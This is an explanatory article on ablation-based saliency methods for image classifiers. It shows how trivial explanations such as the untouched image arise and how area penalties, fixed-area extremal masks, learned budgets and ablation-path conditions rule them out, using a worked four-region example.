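# Trivial explanations in image ablation, and the path conditions that rule them out

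## Ablating an image toward a baseline

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that gives a picture a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "bee", "truck" or "polar bear". It computes the scores through a long chain of arithmetic with learned numbers, and looking at those numbers rarely reveals which part of the picture produced the decision. High accuracy doesn't reveal this either. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, imagine a data set in which only the polar bear pictures contain snow. A classifier could then identify every polar bear picture correctly by detecting the snow and ignoring the bear.

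Saliency methods, also known as attribution methods, try to find the parts of an image that matter for a particular decision by a classifier. Many of them use ablation, which means replacing part of the image, running the classifier again and checking whether the score changes. If covering the snow sharply lowers the "polar bear" score and covering the bear does not, something is wrong with the classifier. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists 26 explanation methods, for images and other kinds of data, that remove parts of the input and measure the effect.

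### The score, the mask and the blend

Let F be the classifier's score for one class, normally the class it gave the untouched image. F lies between 0 and 1 and works like a probability. Let x0 be the image to be explained and x1 the baseline, a neutral image of the same size whose pixels replace whatever the method removes. For the baseline to count as neutral, Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, require only that it show nothing of what gave the original image its class. Ideally, F(x0) is then close to 1 and F(x1) close to 0.

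Some papers measure the network's output on scales that, unlike probability, don't stop at 1. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses log-odds, which is log F − log(1 − F). *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) uses the output before softmax, the step that converts raw outputs to probabilities. An increase in probability from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the log-odds from about 2.2 to 2.9, so a change that looks negligible in one paper can look substantial in another.

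A mask determines how much of the baseline goes where. It holds one value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the baseline pixel. Values in between mix the two:

blended image = (1 − mask) · x0 + mask · x1

The formula applies separately to each colour channel of each pixel. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.8 in the original and 0.4 in the baseline. A mask value of 0.25 gives 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. A mask of all zeros returns the original, x0, and a mask of all ones returns the baseline, x1.

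A mask's area is its average value over all pixels, which is the share of the image that the baseline has replaced. Very different masks can have the same area. A mask with value 1 on a quarter of the image and 0 elsewhere has area 0.25 and replaces that quarter completely. A mask with value 0.25 everywhere also has area 0.25, but it makes every pixel a mix of 75% original image and 25% baseline.

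Papers differ on what a mask value of 1 means. Sagemüller and Verdier use 1 for "replaced", as does *Hide and Seek* (2026), a method that hides one visual concept at a time by filling in the pixels inside its mask. Dabkowski and Gal, Chang and colleagues, and Fong and colleagues use 1 for "kept". Replacing the mask with 1 − mask in their formulas converts them to the first convention. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) use 1 for "kept" in their formulas for constant colour and noise, but their formula for blur, as printed, makes the blur stronger as the mask value rises.

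### What goes in place of the pixels

Ablating pixels replaces their values rather than deleting them, because a typical classifier needs a number in every input position. Even a blank region of an image has some colour. Covert and colleagues note that most models, not only image classifiers, need all their inputs to produce an output, so a method that "removes" an input must first specify what the model will receive instead.

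The simplest choice is a constant colour. Fong and Vedaldi use an average colour, which can be computed in more than one way. Chang and colleagues average each colour channel over the training data, which usually gives a grey, while *Mask What Matters* (2026) averages over the single image in question, so a photograph of a snowfield gets a nearly white filling. Setting pixels to zero does not always make them black, because many networks receive images after a preprocessing step that subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by a standard deviation. After that step, 0 is the mean colour and black is −mean/std, as *Mask What Matters* explains. The 
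phrase "we set the removed pixels to zero" can therefore mean either colour. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) treats the black image and the image that is zero after preprocessing as two separate baselines.

Another option is noise, which gives each pixel a random colour. Fong and Vedaldi draw the values independently from a Gaussian distribution. Dabkowski and Gal add noise to a random constant colour, reasoning that an unpredictable filling makes it harder for a mask to exploit the filling's appearance. When they trained a network to produce masks, they drew a new replacement image each time, using a blurred copy in half the cases and a noisy random colour in the rest.

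With blur, x1 is a strongly smeared copy of x0. Sagemüller and Verdier illustrate their method with a photograph of a bee and its blurred copy. Blur removes fine detail without adding the hard edges that a grey or black patch would. But *Hide and Seek*, which blurs with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, notes that a region's mean colour typically survives largely intact. Dabkowski and Gal observe that blur does little to a seashore or a mountain range, because these already consist of broad, smooth shapes. Covert and colleagues object more formally that the blurred pixels depend on the pixels they replace, so the classifier never works entirely without them.

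There are also two ways to apply a blur, which differ at intermediate mask values. Under the blending formula, a mask value of 0.5 averages the sharp and blurred images, so sharp detail remains at half strength. Fong and Vedaldi instead use the mask to set the width of the blur, so a value of 0.5 gives a medium blur with no sharp detail left. Sagemüller and Verdier tried both and got better results from blending. They suspect that the variable blur removes the finest detail right at the start of the ablation, which may already be enough to change the classifier's behavior.

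Whatever replaces the removed pixels tends to add evidence of its own. In Dabkowski and Gal's example, a plain green patch may be mistaken for grass, raising the scores of "giraffe" and other classes that often appear with grass. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a more worrying case with brain scans. Its classifier correctly finds a tumour in the full scan, but blacking out irrelevant parts changes the result to "healthy" even though the tumour is still visible.

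One response is to have a generative model fill the removed region with something plausible, such as more grass for a hole in a lawn. Chang and colleagues do this, as do Agarwal and Nguyen in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019). The filling then depends on which pixels remain, so x1 is no longer a fixed image that a method can choose in advance. In video, grey or blurred frames interrupt the motion that a model relies on, so *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (2026) replaces a missing frame with a nearby frame that the method has kept, normally the one before it.

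There seems to be no agreed rule for choosing among these baselines, and the 2021 comparison found no systematic pattern in the literature. A poor choice can make an otherwise correct method uninformative. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the existing baselines they tested either left information in the image or produced images too unlike the training data.

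### Keeping little and removing little

Once a baseline is chosen, we can ask how little of the image a mask must keep to preserve the class, or how little it must remove to lose the class. Fong and Vedaldi call these the preservation game and the deletion game, while Dabkowski and Gal speak of the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) takes up the preservation question and defines a sufficient explanation as a minimal sufficient pixel set, which keeps the classification when a mask hides the rest of the image and contains no unnecessary pixels. The set must be minimal because the untouched image also keeps the classification but explains nothing.

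Fong and Vedaldi turn both questions into optimisation problems. In the convention used here, with constants adjusted because they add up mask values where area averages them, the problems are:

- Deletion: find the mask that minimises λ · area + F(blended image).
- Preservation: find the mask that minimises λ · (1 − area) − F(blended image).

The number λ sets the penalty on the area of the image that is removed in deletion or kept in preservation. The higher λ is, the more the score must improve to justify enlarging that area.

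The two questions often lead to different pixels. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph of seals in which the smallest sufficient region contains little more than parts of one seal's face, with whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise the animal from that region, yet the classifier is over 90% confident that it is a seal. The smallest destroying region in the same photograph is much larger, because it has to cover the evidence for seals wherever it appears. Pixels outside a small sufficient region can therefore still be relevant to the classification.

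A mask can also succeed by accident more easily at deletion than at preservation. Chang and colleagues used classifiers with a thousand classes, so a mask can lower the score of one class by accidentally raising any of the other 999, whereas preservation requires the score of one particular class to stay high. They found more artefacts in their deletion maps, especially when they filled the masked region with a plain mean colour, and used preservation for the rest of their experiments. Sagemüller and Verdier use both deletion and preservation, but apply them to a path, a sequence of masks leading from x0 to x1, instead of a single mask.

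### An image with four regions

Readers can check such claims by hand on a small example, an image made of four equal regions, A, B, C and D. A method can keep each region or replace it with the baseline, which gives sixteen possible images. The table lists the original class's score for each image. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Regions kept | Area replaced | Score F |
|---|---|---|
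| ABCD (the untouched image) | 0 | 0.9 |
| ABC | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| BCD | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| ABD or ACD | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| BC | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| AB or AC | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| AD | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| BD or CD | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| B or C | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.75 | 0 |
| Nothing (the baseline) | 1 | 0 |

The image could show a dog whose head spans B and C, with its hindquarters in A and a piece of furniture in D. B and C together are enough to score 0.9, the same as the full image, but either one alone scores only 0.2. A is weaker evidence than the pair, scoring 0.4 alone and adding just 0.05 to B and C. Removing D from the full image raises the score from 0.9 to 0.95, but D makes no difference in any other combination.

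In practice, some regions of an image lower a classifier's score. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the back bumper of a truck, the "truck" score rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Fong and colleagues found that about 15% of a porcupine photograph, with the rest blurred, scored higher than the entire photograph.

The answers to the two questions depend on what counts as survival. If the class survives whenever its score is at least 0.5, no single region is enough to preserve it, but any of the pairs AB, AC and BC is. The smallest removals that destroy the class are the same three pairs. These answers are not very informative. If the threshold is instead 0.9, which is the score of the untouched image and also the level that Fong and colleagues use to pick their smallest mask, BC is the only pair that preserves the class, and removing either B or C alone destroys it.

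The penalized versions can also select different regions for preservation and deletion. With λ = 1, preservation keeps B and C, for a total of 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and no other choice in the table gives a lower total. Deletion with the same λ removes A and either B or C, for a total of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Removing B and C instead would leave A's 0.4, for a higher total of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

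## How the untouched image can satisfy the explanation

Suppose a method only has to find a mask that preserves the class. A mask of all zeros does this, because it leaves the image and its score unchanged. This works for any classifier, image and baseline, since no baseline pixels appear. The mask is a trivial explanation because it gives no information about which parts of the image matter.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur encountered this problem in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) while training networks to output an explanation alongside each prediction. They call a set of input features a baseline sufficient reason if the network still ranks the same class first when all the other features take baseline values. The full set of features always qualifies, so if training rewards only accurate predictions and sufficient reasons, the network may learn to mark more features than necessary. They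 addressed this by adding a training loss term that grows with the size of the marked set.

Deletion has the opposite trivial answer. If the task is to find a mask that stops the model from predicting the class, a mask of all ones works because it replaces the whole image with the baseline. With a neutral baseline, this always succeeds and is as uninformative as removing nothing.

### Passing a threshold and getting the highest score

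In the four-region example, suppose the class survives if its score is at least 0.8. Four of the sixteen images pass: ABCD, ABC, BCD and BC. A method that accepts any passing mask can stop at ABCD, the untouched image. ABCD scores 0.9, so only a threshold above 0.9 would exclude it. Fong and Vedaldi describe preservation as keeping the score at or above its original value, a condition that the untouched image meets exactly.

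A method that looks for the highest score would not return ABCD, because ABC scores 0.95. The untouched image can therefore satisfy a requirement without being the best answer to it. Real classifiers can also score a masked image higher than the original. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025), which trains a small network to produce masks for an image classifier, includes one such image and attributes the classifier's increased confidence to the removal of irrelevant background.

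But maximising the score alone does little to fix this. ABC still contains three quarters of the image, including A, which adds little when B and C are present. If no region lowered the score, the untouched image would also have the highest score. For deletion, removing everything is already optimal in the example because it gives the lowest possible score, 0, although keeping only D does the same.

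Fong and Vedaldi discuss a similar trivial case for image rotations. They treat an explanation as a rule that predicts how a classifier will respond. One such rule is that the response stays the same under any rotation of up to an angle θ. At θ = 0 the rule is trivially true, because the image hasn't moved. A rule for a larger angle also covers all the smaller ones, so they propose choosing the largest angle for which the rule holds, which gives the most informative rule. Their remark doesn't mention masks, but the area penalty in their mask method serves the same purpose. Among the masks that have the desired effect, it favours those that support a stronger claim about the image.

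For preservation, the smallest region that still works supports the strongest claim, but it is hard to find. The four-region example has only 16 combinations to check, while a 224 × 224 pixel image has 2 to the power of 50,176. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest baseline sufficient reason is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, which are common units that set negative values to zero. No known algorithm therefore solves every case quickly as the number of features grows.

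Their approximation result is even more discouraging. With n features, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for any ε above zero. The full set, which is the trivial explanation, is at most n times as large as the smallest non-empty one. So unless all NP problems have fast solutions, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than the trivial explanation in the worst case. Bassan and colleagues point out that these limits don't directly determine how long heuristic methods take in practice. The methods below are heuristics that allow mask values between 0 and 1 and improve the mask step by step, using the gradient of the classifier's score.

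### Penalising the area

The simplest remedy is the area penalty from Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game. With the sign reversed, the method maximises

F(blended image) − λ · share kept

where the share kept is 1 − area. The table gives the totals for the best choice at each size in the four-region example.

| Regions kept | Share kept | Score F | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 2 |
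|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −1.1 |
| ABC | 0.75 | 0.95 | **0.875** | 0.575 | −0.55 |
| BC | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | **0.65** | −0.1 |
| A | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.275 | −0.1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The penalty rules out the untouched image, but the answer now depends on λ. The method keeps ABC when λ is below 0.2 and BC when λ is between 0.2 and 1.8. Above 1.8 it keeps nothing, which is as useless an explanation as keeping everything. Deletion has the opposite problem, because its penalty applies to the area removed. Once λ exceeds 1.4, the penalty for removing any region is larger than the gain, so the best mask for deletion is the untouched image.

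No value of λ can produce A, even though A is the best single region, because for every λ either BC or keeping nothing has a total at least as high. Trying every λ would therefore not show us the best region at every size.

Which regions the method keeps also depends on the scale of the score. With λ = 0.5, it keeps BC if the scores are probabilities, but ABC if they are log-odds, because ABC then totals 2.57 and BC 1.95. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) instead minimise −log F plus a size penalty, and fill the removed area with pixels from a random training image. Under that objective, keeping nothing is no longer an option in our example, because −log 0 is infinite. At λ = 2, the choice is again BC.

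This is essentially the objection that Fong and colleagues raise against the earlier method. The score, the area and the smoothness of the mask have no common unit, so different weights give different masks and there is no clear way to compare them. In *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, for example, the mask covers only a small distinctive part of the object when the weights on area and smoothness are heavy, and expands to cover the entire object as they decrease.

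Fong and Vedaldi's own settings vary too. Their default weight for deletion is 0.0001, applied to the sum of the mask values. They use 0.001 for drawing boxes around objects, where they suppress the five highest-scoring classes together. The effect of the default weight depends on how many mask values are summed. They optimise a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values and then enlarge it. If the sum runs over those 784 values, as their formula indicates, removing the whole image adds a penalty of 0.078. Removing a further tenth of the image is then worthwhile if it lowers the class probability by more than about 0.008. A penalty this small mostly affects which mask is chosen among those that all suppress the class.

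The starting point helps keep the search away from trivial answers. Fong and Vedaldi start with the smallest circle at the centre of the image that, when blurred, removes 99% of the score that blurring the whole image would remove. A search that improves the mask in small steps may never reach a very different mask, so the result can depend on where the search began.

An area penalty requires choosing λ, and usually a second weight for smoothness. *Extremal Contours* (2025) tries to avoid choosing λ by adjusting the weight automatically during the search for the smallest region that preserves the network's internal representation of the image. None of these penalties guarantees that the remaining region preserves the class for the right reason, since a small mask can also be adversarial.

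### Fixing the area and then finding the smallest

Fong and colleagues remove the trade-off between score and area by searching one area at a time. They call the result an extremal perturbation, and it takes two steps:

1. For each share a of the image, find the mask m(a) that keeps exactly that share and gives the highest score F.
2. Choose a*, the smallest a for which the score under m(a) is at least F₀.

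The first step compares only masks of equal size, so the method needs no rule for weighing score against mask size. In the second step, the trivial explanation guarantees that a solution exists, because the untouched image always passes if F₀ is no higher than the original score. The search for the smallest a then replaces the untouched image with a smaller mask if one passes.

In the example, the best choices for the four sizes are A with a score of 0.4, BC with 0.9, ABC with 0.95 and ABCD with 0.9. If the threshold F₀ is 0.9, the score of the untouched image, the method returns BC. It also returns BC for any lower threshold above 0.4, and it returns A for a threshold of 0.4 or a little lower. The answer still depends on the threshold someone chooses, but the threshold now clearly specifies how much of the original score must be kept.

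An extremal mask also lets us infer something about masks that the method doesn't return. If BC is the smallest choice that reaches 0.9, every smaller choice must score below 0.9. This inference holds only if the search finds the best mask for each area. A gradient search on a real image can miss it, in which case a smaller sufficient region may exist.

Keeping the area fixed during such a search takes some care. The average mask value is not enough, because a faint mask over the whole image can have the right average too. Counting the values close to 0 or 1 would require another setting to define "close". Fong and colleagues instead sort the mask values and compare the sorted list with the list that a perfect mask would have. In the convention used here, a perfect mask that keeps half of four regions gives 0, 0, 1, 1 after sorting. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences from this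 list:

- A mask with values 0.1, 1, 0.2 and 0.9 becomes 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1 after sorting. Its penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.06.
- A mask of 0.5 everywhere has a penalty of 4 × 0.25 = 1.

Because the mask values are sorted, the penalty controls only the size of the removed area and pushes the values toward 0 and 1, while the score determines which regions are removed. The penalty has a weight, but unlike λ, the user doesn't need to balance it against the score. It only has to be large enough for the mask to meet the constraint almost exactly. In the experiments, the weight starts at 300 and doubles twice over 1,600 steps. The search starts from the untouched image, and the constraint forces it away from there.

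Without further limits, the best mask for a given area could be a scatter of isolated pixels, so Fong and colleagues allow only smooth masks. They spread each kept point over its neighbourhood with a fixed, rounded profile and take the largest value where several overlap. Averaging instead would weaken the kept points, so the mask would no longer be close to 0 or 1.

Their porcupine photograph, in which about 15% of the image scores higher than the whole, shows why the threshold must be distinguished from the maximum score. Searching for the highest score at any size might return a larger region than necessary. With the original score as the threshold, the search can stop at 15% or less. The deletion version gives a similar size for this photograph, since blurring about 20% of the image has nearly the same effect as blurring all of it.

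Fong and colleagues also tested whether the best score ever falls as the area increases, for areas smaller than a*. It never fell for 98.45% of the images in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The porcupine and the step from ABC to ABCD are consistent with this result, because in both cases the score drops at areas larger than a*, which the test leaves out.

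The user still chooses the threshold, the baseline, the smoothness of the masks and the areas to try, although the paper presents the method as having no tunable settings left in the optimisation. Fong and colleagues tried areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in their main experiments. If 10% fails and 20% succeeds, the method reports 20%, though 11% might have been enough. *Extremal Contours* also has a fixed-area version and finds, as expected, that keeping less of the image preserves less of the network's representation.

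We could also avoid choosing a threshold by looking at the masks for all areas together, but masks found by separate searches may not fit inside one another. In the example, the best single region is A and the best pair is BC, which doesn't contain A. Sagemüller and Verdier instead optimise a whole path of masks, under conditions that allow the untouched image only as the path's starting point.

### Learning the budget

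A method can also adjust the area during the search. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, do this with a method called SEAMS. It gives each pixel a positive number u and computes how much of the pixel to keep:

keep value = α · u / mean(u), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here the mask is 1 minus the keep value. The budget α starts at 0.25 and changes along with the mask. Suppose α is 0.5 and the four regions have u = 0.2, 2.4, 1.2 and 0.2, with a mean of 1. Multiplying each u by α and dividing by the mean gives keep values of 0.1, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and the limit reduces 1.2 to 1. The average keep value is then 0.45, so the share kept can fall below α but never exceed it. Increasing u for one region raises the mean and leaves less for the others, which tends to drive the keep values toward 0 or 1.

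Nothing in this formula stops α from growing to 1, and at α = 1 equal values of u keep the entire image. The protection comes from the loss, which SEAMS minimises:

loss = squared change in the output + 2 · α

The output can be the probability of a class or one of the network's internal representations. SEAMS measures the change in output after random crops, rotations and colour shifts, so that the mask doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. Apart from the effect of these distortions, the untouched image produces no change, so it satisfies the first term as well as any image can. Maximising the score would favour ABC over ABCD, but the first term would give ABC a small penalty because its score differs from the original by 0.05.

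For a class probability, the squared change can't exceed 1, so keeping nothing gives a loss of at most 1. Any budget above 0.5 gives a larger loss, and the untouched image gives a loss of about 2. The weight on the second term therefore rules out the trivial explanation for every image, but it may also rule out too much. If we apply the same loss to the four-region example, with the share kept in place of α, A has a loss of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 and BC has a loss of 1. The method would keep A, although A's score is only 0.4. With a weight of 0.5, it would keep BC.

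In real images, pieces much smaller than a quarter can preserve a class probability. On ten test images, the average budget was between 1.0% and 1.7% of the image, depending on the network. With a blurred copy filling the remaining area, the average probability of the class was between 0.85 and 0.96.

These figures depend heavily on the blur. When Trędowicz and colleagues replaced the blur with grey for one of the networks, the average probability fell from 0.934 to 0.682, and the probability for a picture of a spaniel fell from 0.932 to 0.341. During the search, SEAMS fills a fully removed pixel with a mixture of blur and a strongly distorted copy of the image, with weight α on the distorted copy. At a budget of 1.5%, the mixture is 98.5% blur. The pixels that SEAMS keeps are therefore enough together with the blurred surroundings, and the paper recommends reading them that way.

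In a larger comparison, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest and filled in the rest by interpolation. SEAMS retained an average class probability of 74.2% on one network and 76.3% on another. The next best method reached 56.4% and 58.9%, and extremal perturbations reached 23.7% and 26.2%. When the researchers instead removed the highest-ranked pixels first, to see how quickly the class was lost, SEAMS came fourth on the first network and third on the second. We would expect this from a method that looks for a small sufficient region. In a picture of a basket of strawberries, it may mark only one or a few of them, and the others still support the class after those are removed.

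The interpolation test is also easier to pass than it appears. On a smaller network, the 10% of pixels that SEAMS chose retained 58.8% of the class probability, but a randomly scattered 10% retained 51.6%. Interpolation reconstructs much of the picture from scattered pixels, so part of a high result can come from the interpolation itself.

Users who adopt SEAMS accept its area penalty, which has a weight of 2 for all networks and outputs. They also choose which output to preserve and how long to run the search. In a test on 100 images, 50 steps took 4.9 seconds per image and gave 79.6% with the top 10% of pixels kept, while 500 steps took 49.4 seconds and gave 73.1%. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, which leaves fewer pixels with a meaningful rank. The size of the explanation therefore depends partly on when the search stops.

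## Fixing the endpoints and the speed of the path

Sagemüller and Verdier write φ(t) for a path's mask at time t, where t runs from 0 to 1 and only marks a position in the sequence. In their paper, which appeared in 2022 and which they revised in 2023, φ is an ablation path if it meets three conditions:

- Endpoint conditions: φ(0) is 0 at every pixel and φ(1) is 1 at every pixel, so the path starts at the untouched image x0 and ends at the baseline x1.
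- Monotonicity: if t1 ≤ t2, then φ(t1) ≤ φ(t2) at every pixel, so removed pixels stay removed.
- Constant speed: the area of φ(t) equals t. At t = 0.3, the baseline has replaced exactly 30% of the image.

The retaining score of a path is the integral of the classifier's score along it:

retaining score = ∫ F(blended image at time t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1

Since the total time is 1, this integral is the average of F over time. A program can approximate it by dividing the time into equal slots and averaging the images' scores across them. The dissipating score is 1 minus the retaining score, so it is high when the class disappears early. Users can choose which score to maximise based on what they want to know, but bad timing can inflate either one.

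Sagemüller and Verdier introduce these conditions to bring several saliency methods into one framework, and don't present them as a fix for trivial explanations. But the conditions do exclude some trivial explanations, and adding the conditions one at a time shows what each one excludes.

### Waiting at the original image

Without conditions, a path can use the all-zero mask at every moment. It then stays at x0, so its retaining score is F(x0), which is 0.9 in the four-region example. If the classifier gives the original image a score of 1, this path also scores 1, and no other path can score higher.

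The endpoint conditions exclude this path, but they allow one that is almost identical. Its mask is 0 everywhere for t < 1 and 1 everywhere at t = 1, so it starts at the original and ends at the baseline, as required. Its score is still F(x0), because a single instant adds nothing to an integral. Monotonicity doesn't exclude it either, since no mask value decreases.

Requiring the path to pass through intermediate images barely helps. Suppose the time is divided into 100 slots, and a path keeps all four regions, ABCD, for the first 97. It then keeps three, two and one regions for one slot each, and reaches the baseline at the end of the last slot. The best order removes D, A, C and then B, so the last three slots score 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2, and the average is (97 × 0.9 + 2.05) / 100 = 0.8935. The worst order removes B, A, C and then D, so the last three slots score 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the average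 is 0.881.

The first order keeps the dog's head (B and C) until half the image is gone, while the second destroys it at the first step, but their scores differ by only 0.0125. With N slots the difference is 1.25/N, so a longer wait can make it arbitrarily small. When a search can adjust the timing, finding a good order therefore improves the score very little.

A path can score higher by staying at ABC than by staying at ABCD. One that leaves ABCD after one slot, keeps ABC for 97 slots and then spends one slot each on BC and B scores 0.9415. This path shows that D lowers the score, but it gets nearly all of its score from an image that still contains three quarters of the original, and the order in which it removes the other regions hardly affects its score.

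The dissipating score has the opposite problem. A path can score highly by reaching the baseline quickly and staying there. Suppose it spends one slot on ABCD, one slot each with three, two and one regions remaining, and the other 96 slots on the baseline. Removing B, A, C and then D gives an average F of 0.017 and a dissipating score of 0.983. The order D, A, C, B, which preserves the class for as long as possible, still scores 0.9705.

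### Replacing the image at a constant speed

Constant speed prevents the path from waiting at either end. At t = 0.25 it has replaced exactly a quarter of the image, and it is at x0 only at t = 0 and at x1 only at t = 1. In the four-region example, removing each region now takes a quarter of the time, and the order of removal makes a large difference to the score.

| Timing | Order D, A, C, B | Order B, A, C, D | Difference |
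|---|---|---|---|
| Retaining score, 97 of 100 slots at ABCD | 0.8935 | 0.881 | 0.0125 |
| Retaining score, one region per quarter | 0.7375 | 0.425 | 0.3125 |
| Dissipating score, 96 of 100 slots at the baseline | 0.9705 | 0.983 | 0.0125 |
| Dissipating score, one region per quarter | 0.2625 | 0.575 | 0.3125 |

The scores for removing one region per quarter are approximations. At constant speed, each region has to fade over its quarter of the time, because removing it all at once would make the area jump by 0.25. Our example has no scores for partly faded regions, so the averages use the image at the start of each quarter, with four, three, two and one regions kept. Using the image at the end of each quarter would lower every retaining score by 0.225, whatever the order, so the ranking would stay the same.

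A speed limit prevents a path from waiting only if the limit is exactly the normal speed. If the area may grow at up to twice the normal speed, a path can still wait for half of the time and then catch up, and a limit of ten times the normal speed allows a wait of 90%. A limit of exactly the normal speed is the same as requiring constant speed, because a path that falls behind can never catch up.

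Constant speed also gives the retaining score a meaning in terms of the image. Sagemüller and Verdier consider a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1. If its output is 1 until time t* and 0 afterwards, the retaining score is t*. Because the path has constant speed, t* is also the area of the mask at that moment. Maximising the retaining score therefore means replacing as much of the image as possible before the class disappears. Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game has the same aim but uses a single mask.

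Combined with monotonicity, constant speed also limits how quickly the masks can change. Sagemüller and Verdier prove that the average change in mask value between any two times equals the time that has passed. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, replacing one pixel completely takes at least 1/50,176 of the path. Without monotonicity, a path could instantly switch which half of the image is masked, since the mask's area would remain 0.5.

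The condition measures mask area, however, not visible change. Suppose half of a photograph is perfectly even sky, which blurring leaves unchanged. A path can replace the sky first, so that the blended image is identical to x0 and the score stays at F(x0) until t = 0.5, even though the path meets all three conditions. Unlike waiting, this does show that the classifier gives the same score with the blurred sky. But any baseline that matched the original there would give the same result, so it doesn't show what the score would be if the sky were really gone.

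### Re-timing a path

Sagemüller and Verdier describe constant speed as more of a normalisation than a requirement, because any path meeting the other two conditions can be turned into an ablation path by changing its timing. Their proof shows why this is consistent with the example above, in which constant speed was the only condition that stopped the waiting.

Let m(t) be the area of the mask at time t on a path that meets the endpoint conditions and monotonicity. As t goes from 0 to 1, m(t) also goes from 0 to 1 and never decreases. The proof builds a new path, ψ, whose mask at time s has area s:

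1. If the old path has the same area at two different times, it has the same mask at both. By monotonicity, the later mask minus the earlier one is nowhere negative. Its average is zero, so it must be zero at every pixel.
2. If the old path has area s at some time, ψ(s) is the mask at that time. By the first step, it doesn't matter which time we choose if there are several.
3. If the old path jumps over the area s, take the masks just before and just after the jump, with areas s1 and s2. ψ(s) mixes them in proportion: it is the first mask plus (s − s1)/(s2 − s1) times the difference between them. The area of this mixture is s.

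The first step removes waits. However long the path stays at one area, it has only one mask there, and the re-timed path passes through that mask instantly. The third step turns a jump into a gradual fade. For example, if a path jumps from ABCD to ABC, the re-timed path at s = 0.1 has a mask value of 0.4 on D and 0 elsewhere, which gives the required area of 0.1.

The proof assumes that the old path contains the masks on either side of a jump. If the path only approaches one of them, the limit can take its place, since mask values that move in one direction between 0 and 1 always converge. But monotonicity is essential, because a path that keeps BC at one time and AD at another has two different masks with area 0.5, and the construction doesn't determine which one belongs at s = 0.5.

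A path that stays at x0 and then jumps straight to the baseline contains only the areas 0 and 1. Re-timing fills in everything between them with the uniform fade, which treats every pixel alike. This removes the false advantage of waiting and produces a valid ablation path, but the new path reveals no more about the regions than the original did.

Re-timing a path can change its score substantially. Suppose a uniform fade stays at x0 until t = 0.99, then blends every pixel into the baseline during the last hundredth of the time. Suppose also that the classifier's score is 1 until the blend reaches 60% and 0 after that. The retaining score is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.996. Re-timing spreads the same fade over the full time from 0 to 1, which lowers the retaining score to 0.6.

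A second path might run at constant speed and preserve the class until it has replaced 80% of the image, so it scores 0.8. The delayed fade appears far better than this path before re-timing but is clearly worse afterward. Re-timing changes only how long a path spends on each image.

We can get the same correction by changing the score and leaving the path alone. If the area changes smoothly, substituting s = m(t) into the integral gives

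retaining score after re-timing = ∫ F(blended image at time t) · m′(t) dt

where m′(t) is the speed at which the area grows. While the path waits, m′(t) is 0, so the wait contributes nothing. In the delayed fade, the area grows at speed 100 during the last hundredth of the time, and the score is 100 × 0.006 = 0.6, as before.

A condition and a correction work equally well for fixing the timing, as long as either is applied before the scores are compared. Re-timing a path after a search has chosen it for its uncorrected score is too late, because the search will mostly have selected for long waits, and the order of removal could be almost arbitrary. Sagemüller and Verdier's algorithm avoids this by re-timing the path in every round of the search.

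Timing matters even when the paths come from other saliency methods. Many of these methods produce a heat map, which scores each pixel's importance. Sagemüller and Verdier turn a heat map into a path by removing each pixel once the threshold log(t/(1 − t)) exceeds its score. The threshold rises from minus infinity to plus infinity as t goes from 0 to 1, so the path removes the least important pixels first and has removed every pixel by t = 1.

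Suppose a heat map assigns −1 to D, 1 to A, 2 to C and 3 to B. The threshold passes −1 at t = 0.27, 1 at t = 0.73, 2 at t = 0.88 and 3 at t = 0.95. The path spends almost half its time at ABC, and its retaining score is about 0.83. Multiplying all the values by ten preserves the ranking, but the path then spends nearly all its time at ABC and scores about 0.95. With one region per quarter, both versions score 0.7375. Sagemüller and Verdier note that a path built this way still needs re-timing before it is an ablation path.

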